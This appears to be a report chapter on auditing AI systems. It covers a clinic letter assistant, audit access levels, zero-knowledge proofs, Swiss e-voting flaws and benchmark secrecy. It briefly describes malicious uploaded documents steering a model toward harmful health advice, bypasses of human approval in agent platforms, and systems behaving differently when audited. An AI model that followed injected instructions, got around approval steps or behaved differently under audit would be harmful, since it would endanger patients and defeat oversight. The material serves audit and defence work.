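An independent rebuild gives the auditor the hashes that the running programs should have. Attestation can then confirm that a rented machine loaded those programs, but neither check shows how the parts of the stack behave together.

Korczynski and Korczynski tested an application that answers questions about documents its user uploads. One of their attacks, which would worry the clinic, used a malicious document to make the model give harmful health recommendations. They could demonstrate the harm but could not point to a line of code that caused it. They found the problem by thinking about how people would use the application, and a reviewer who only read the source code could easily have missed it.

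The clinic's auditor should therefore test a complete copy of the assistant, using the versions on the component list. Some of the invented patients should have letters from outside the clinic containing false medical claims or hidden instructions. Others should have questions that only one guideline answers, which would expose a mismatched search index. The auditor should also try to bypass the doctor's approval, since Trail of Bits bypassed similar approval steps in three agent platforms and ran commands that no one had approved.

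An audit should test more than security. A letter assistant could be secure and still write worse letters for patients whose records are partly in another language. IQT Labs' *AI Assurance* describes how FakeFinder, a tool for detecting manipulated videos, was examined for ethics, user experience and bias as well as cybersecurity. IQT Labs had built the tool itself, so this was closer to a self-assessment than an audit, but the range of topics is a good model.

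### Remaining doubts and repeated audits

The auditor's conclusion should be as specific as the claim. For the claim that the running software is the published software, the conclusion might read: "On 3 November the harness and monitor matched our own builds from commits 9e27 and c315. We checked the publisher and hash of PyTorch but did not rebuild it. We did not examine the GPU firmware." A reader can see from this what another auditor could usefully do next.

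The conclusion also applies only to the system as of a given date, because any later change may affect it. The connections on the component list show what each change affects. A new prompt does not affect the claim about addresses, but the clinic has to test the letters again. A new embedding model requires a new index and a new test of the search. A new version of the monitor requires reviewing the changed lines, rebuilding the monitor and trying a forbidden address again, but not repeating the medical tests. If two per cent of the 12,000 lines behind the claim about patient data changed every month, reading each month's changes would take little more than an hour.

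The clinic can notice harmful changes sooner if it records the version of the component list with every letter. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a team whose system starts to give worse answers after three changes in two weeks: a rebuilt index, a stricter filter and an edited prompt. Without a record of which versions produced which answer, the team can't tell which change to undo.

### Evidence outside the repository

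For some of the nine steps, the auditor needs evidence that isn't in any public repository, such as live settings. NCC Group's work for Google included reviewing the configuration that limits which outgoing calls the service can make. The clinic's auditor should read the network rules from the machines, because the file in the clinic's records may be out of date.

The auditor also needs a list of everyone who can change the approved addresses, log in to the servers or publish a new version of the harness, and should compare it with a list of current staff. The access list should include automated accounts and old credentials, as the attack on Ultralytics showed.

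Incident records include letters that doctors had to correct, dismissed alarms, and complaints. Complaints led Anthropic's engineers to find their three server faults. If the clinic has no recorded incidents, the auditor should ask the doctors whether they know how to report one.

Staff practice is the hardest to document. The clinic relies on doctors to read every draft, but its log records only that they clicked "approve". The auditor could place 40 drafts with a wrong dose among the real ones, using invented patients and undeliverable addresses. If the doctors catch all 40, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 8 per cent of such errors. The test drafts should arrive over several months, because doctors who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual.

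## Public source compared with private access for auditors

A company selling a closed assistant could reasonably offer to let independent specialists examine the source code, though the clinic itself would never see it. The specialists would also see the live settings, training records and staff practices, which no public repository contains. If they are competent and honest, their report could justify more confidence than published code that nobody has read. The report's value depends on what the specialists may examine, who pays them and how much they may tell the clinic.

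### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Run test questions and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Use that information to guide attacks |
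| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Find stronger attacks, study the model's internals, look for suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to their causes and choose better tests |

Published weights give everyone white-box access. Published source code gives only part of outside-the-box access, because the developer's internal test results and the settings of a live service usually stay private.

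Casper and colleagues object to audits that rely on black-box access alone. Nobody can try every input, so such an audit can find failures but can't show that none exist. The auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

For example, the weights help an auditor find small changes to a picture that would make an image classifier fail. With the weights, the auditor can compute the gradient, which is the effect of a tiny change in each input number, in a single calculation. Without them, the simplest method is to change one number at a time and query the model again. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, so one estimate takes about 150,000 queries. Cleverer methods need fewer queries but give rougher estimates.

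Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by tiny amounts. But Casper and colleagues note that researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

White-box auditors can also train a model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back. But methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are still imperfect, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proof about undetectable backdoors applies equally to private auditors and the public.

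*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the particular system, works with any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that holds only if the auditor queries the service that customers use and the developer can't identify the auditor's requests. Otherwise, the system could behave differently under audit, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test, a practice exposed in 2015.

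Some companies have argued against deeper access. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for a trained model, whose behaviour the code doesn't reveal, but very little for checking the clinic's claim about where patient data can go.

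Developers also worry that auditors will leak their models. One solution is to run the auditor's programs on the developer's servers and return only the results. However, enough detailed results could still reveal the model. For example, an auditor who learns that an internal value of 2, multiplied by a secret weight, gives 0.6 can calculate that the weight is 0.3. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

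Auditors' access has changed slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025. A few collaborations with government institutes had tested deeper access, including to internal documents. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had also tried running the model and the evaluator's tests in isolated hardware to protect both, but only with small systems that were not in production.

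### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has checked directly and how much the auditor has taken on trust:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on and off, and limited internal information | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
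| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion |
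| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested enough. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

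Auditors at every level need material that isn't in any public repository, and wouldn't be even if a company published all its code. Even an AAL-1 auditor receives internal information and can switch off filters that customers can't. An AAL-2 auditor compares the release checklist with what staff say happened.

However, the highest level, AAL-4, also calls for open-source tools, with machine-checked proofs, to record where models and data came from. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy people who suspect everyone involved, including governments that distrust each other. They would have little reason to accept results from a checking program they couldn't read.

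Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because many details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, and might benefit from more demand for audits. Their argument is convincing for live security settings and staff interviews, but weaker for ordinary code such as the clinic's harness, which a company can publish while still giving auditors private access to the rest.

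The levels also apply to whole companies rather than to a single claim. An auditor can examine a company's best-known product carefully and miss a riskier version built for one customer. A company can also relax a filter the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when one of them changes. At AAL-2, auditors also compare the model they tested with the one in service. The clinic would need both safeguards to use such an audit to support its claim that the model answering is the one it tested.

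Their framework concerns developers of closed-weight models, and only part of it applies to open-weight ones. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own server controls many of the settings and records its auditor needs, and can hand them over.

### Proving a property of hidden software

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework that organises such proofs into repeatable audits. Their main example is a bank that has to show that its credit scores come from an approved but secret model:

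1. The bank rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit, and gives the auditor a hash of it.
2. The bank runs the model on an approved record *x* and gets a score *y*. It then produces a proof that the circuit *C* and the secret weights *w* satisfy *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.
3. The auditor's program checks the proof against the hash. It accepts or rejects the proof without learning *w*.

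Suppose the model has only two weights, and that the score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The record is (1, 5) and the score is 13. The weights could be (3, 2), (8, 1) or many other pairs, so the score alone doesn't reveal them. The hash stops the bank from using (3, 2) for one customer and (8, 1) for the next.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. For a model with 110 parameters, a proof took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as the 4.7 millionths of a second it took to run the model. Checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. For the largest model tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, producing a proof took 7.8 seconds. A version with 0.4 million parameters took just as long, because the software padded both calculations to the same size. These times are therefore a poor guide to proof times for language models, which can have thousands of times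 as many parameters.

A company could reduce the average computing needed for proofs by proving only a random sample of its answers. If it proved one answer in 1,000, an auditor would receive about 100 proofs for every 100,000 answers. If 1 per cent of the answers came from a different model, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

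The auditor still has to trust that the cryptography is sound, that the proof software works correctly and, for some methods, that the setup procedure was secure. The proof concerns a rounded version of the model, which might choose a different token from the original when the top candidates are nearly tied. The proof also covers only the model that the bank committed to, which may not be the one in service. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest using remote attestation to check that the two match.

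Most importantly, somebody has to decide whether the proved statement is the one that matters. A proof that the approved model calculated a score doesn't show that the score is fair. The experiments also proved only that models had performed certain calculations, not that source code had certain properties. A supplier could not use such proofs to show that a hidden agent harness has no vulnerabilities, because no known calculation settles that question for a large program.

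### Swiss Post's voting system

Electronic voting in Switzerland shows what can go wrong with such proofs and what outsiders can find when they read them. Swiss Post offered sVote, a system developed by the Spanish company Scytl. It used zero-knowledge proofs to show that nobody had altered the votes.

*How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues) describes two versions of Swiss Post's e-voting system. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016, and it was certified for up to half of their voters. Certification at that level required individual verifiability, which means that each voter receives secret codes by post and checks that the system returns the right ones. Version 2.1 was up for certification for all voters, which also required proof that the final count was correct. Swiss law required the source code to be published, and Swiss Post released it in February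 2019.

Researchers soon found serious flaws. One concerned the servers that shuffle encrypted votes to hide who cast them. Each server has to prove that it only changed the order of the votes. The proof uses commitments, which fix a number without revealing it. In a common type of commitment, the server chooses a random number *r* and commits to a number *m* by publishing:

*g*^*m* × *h*^*r*

Here *g* and *h* are public numbers. The commitment is binding only if nobody knows a number *t* for which *h* = *g*^*t*. Suppose a dishonest server knows that *t* is 2 and commits to *m* = 5 with *r* = 3. The commitment equals *g*^(5 + 2 × 3), or *g*¹¹. The server can later claim that *m* was 7 and *r* was 2, because 7 + 2 × 2 is also 11. Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* that the equivalent weakness in sVote let an authority alter votes and still produce a proof that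 passed verification. The system provided no evidence that its public numbers had been chosen safely.

Another flaw affected individual verifiability. In this kind of proof, the prover normally has to answer a random challenge that they can't predict. To avoid a live exchange, sVote calculated the challenge by hashing the details of the proof, but it left part of the statement being proved out of the hash. A malicious program on the voter's computer could choose that part afterwards and submit a meaningless vote while the voter still received all the right codes.

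On 12 March, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* said that the shuffling flaw did not affect the system already in use, which had no such proof of the final count. Later that month, the Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) announced the flaw in individual verifiability, on which the existing system relied. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the vote in May, and the Chancellery began reviewing its licensing and certification procedures. Haines and colleagues confirm that version 1.0 shared one of the weaknesses they found.

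Tech Monitor (2019) reported that the system had been through several audits. Certification and years of use had not exposed a weakness in version 1.0. Version 2.1 had not yet been certified, so the case doesn't show that a completed certification missed every flaw. Haines and colleagues also found that one report on the system's security described a decryption proof that appeared correct, while the software used a different and faulty one. A reviewer who read only the report could reasonably have approved it.

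The researchers found the problem partly because the code had been published and partly because they specialised in this kind of cryptography. Few other readers could have recognised it. Haines and colleagues argue that without a legal right to examine such systems, only people who want to exploit flaws have an incentive to look for them. This overstates the case, since paid auditors have an incentive too. But they also found that an election system in New South Wales shared one of the flaws, and they could not check the systems of many other countries that used Scytl's software but had not published the code.

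### What the later Swiss programme found

Switzerland now combines public source with private access for auditors of its e-voting system. Swiss Post has published the security-related parts of the revised system since 2021 and pays outsiders who report confirmed flaws. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *examination of systems*, it has also commissioned independent experts since July 2021 to examine the cryptographic protocol, software, infrastructure and operations, and to try to break into the system.

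The results of Swiss Post's own programme vary with what people examined:

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early private bounty programme | The system, for invited researchers | 24% of reports accepted; one showed how an attacker could recover the possible voter codes |
| Public programme to June 2024 | Published code and documents, and tests of the system | 344 reports; none critical, five of high severity |
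| Public programme, July to September 2025 | The same | 103 reports; five led to improvements in the code, 84 rejected, 14 still under review |
| Intrusion test, summer 2025 | The live test infrastructure | 26 reports; none about cryptography or source code |
| Intrusion test, 2026 | The same, with an outer layer of protection removed for 20 chosen testers | 85 reports; six confirmed |

Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme* credits the finding about voter codes to Thomas Haines, who had helped expose the flaws of 2019. The most serious problem found in the 2026 test threatened the voting server's availability but not the security of votes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

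The two intrusion tests attracted many people but apparently little cryptographic expertise. Swiss Post (2026) counted visits from 5,479 network addresses in 107 countries, but this count does not show how many visitors understood the proofs. The 2025 test would probably not have found the flaws of 2019, because people found those by reading the specification and the code.

Most reports are also wrong or irrelevant. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists a rejection rate of 82 per cent for that quarter, and somebody had to assess every report. Swiss Post had paid a total of about €246,000 in rewards before the 2026 test, which is less than the estimated cost of one AAL-1 audit. That figure excludes the salaries of the people who assess the reports and the cost of the Chancellery's separate examinations.

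Publishing only part of a system's source code can leave outsiders unsure how serious a flaw is. In March 2021, researchers reported that Swiss Post's voting system checked whether a message had a valid signature, but not whether the right party had signed it. They could not tell whether an attack would go unnoticed, because Swiss Post had not yet published the relevant part of the program that verifies elections.

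### When tests should stay secret

Publishing a test can change what it measures, because developers may train on the answers, deliberately or by accident. A model that can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and has memorised the answers to a random 20 per cent will score 68 per cent. Publishing an inference server's source code doesn't create this problem, because the server still does the same thing.

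SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, shows both sides of the problem. A model proposes a repair for each task, and test code checks whether it works. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

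Because the tasks were public, anyone could check them for faults, but the answers also got into training data. Keeping a benchmark secret makes such leaks less likely, but fewer people can then notice that a test is wrong.

Partial disclosure is a reasonable compromise. The maker of a benchmark can publish the scoring program, the rules for writing tasks and a random sample of tasks, while independent reviewers check the rest in private. Suppose it publishes 100 of 500 tasks and outsiders find 16 faulty ones. Probably about 10 to 24 per cent of the whole set is then faulty. Readers would know how far to trust the scores, though only the private reviewers could correct the hidden tasks. The maker could also publish a hash of the hidden tasks at the start and the tasks themselves when it retires the benchmark, as Anthropic does with its embargoed findings.

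A test can stop being secret the first time somebody uses it, because a developer that runs the model can record the questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the developer can't see the auditor's tests. The clinic has an easier task because it can run the tests on its own server. It can publish how it tests letters and keep its invented patients private.

### Who pays, and who may publish

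An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for this audit is fixed. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that limit because there are few leading developers.

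Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they assess. The Swiss examinations come closer to this, since the Chancellery commissions the experts and Swiss Post doesn't choose them.

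Openness doesn't remove conflicts of interest. A company that runs a bounty programme decides which reports to pay for. A supplier can also pay for a flattering review of open-source code, though anyone who doubts that review can commission another.

Auditors need the right to publish their findings as much as they need access to the code. Swiss Post's terms of access in 2019 prohibited researchers from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the system's owners about it, so each new message could extend the wait. Lewis and her colleagues avoided these terms because they used a copy of the code circulating online. She told Tech Monitor that an organisation that benefits from running a voting system should not decide what researchers disclose and when.

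Private AI audits often have similar restrictions. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, and some do not name the evaluators. They propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

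### What the law requires

Swiss law gives the public unusually strong rights over voting software. Anyone may examine, modify, compile and run the source code for research, and publish the results. The cantons must also offer a permanent bounty programme.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers who publish their models can be exempt from some documentation duties. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on their models. Article 53 waives both duties if a model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The waiver doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

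Waiving documentation requirements for developers who release a model's weights makes sense for facts that outsiders can establish from the weights. But the weights don't reveal how the developer trained and tested the model, and under such a waiver an auditor could receive less documentation for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A clinic using an open-weight model should still ask for the training and testing records, since the waiver doesn't replace the evidence they contain.

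California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments. It does not require an independent audit. Brundage and colleagues find that neither this law nor New York's RAISE Act covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with these laws would not assess such harms.

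The clinic can settle some of these matters by contract. It should choose and pay its own auditor, set the fee before the work starts, and let the auditor publish the findings after an agreed date, leaving out patient data and unfixed flaws. If it buys a closed product, it should ask the supplier for the audit's scope, the kind of access the auditor had, and the full list of findings, including any flaws the supplier decided not to fix.
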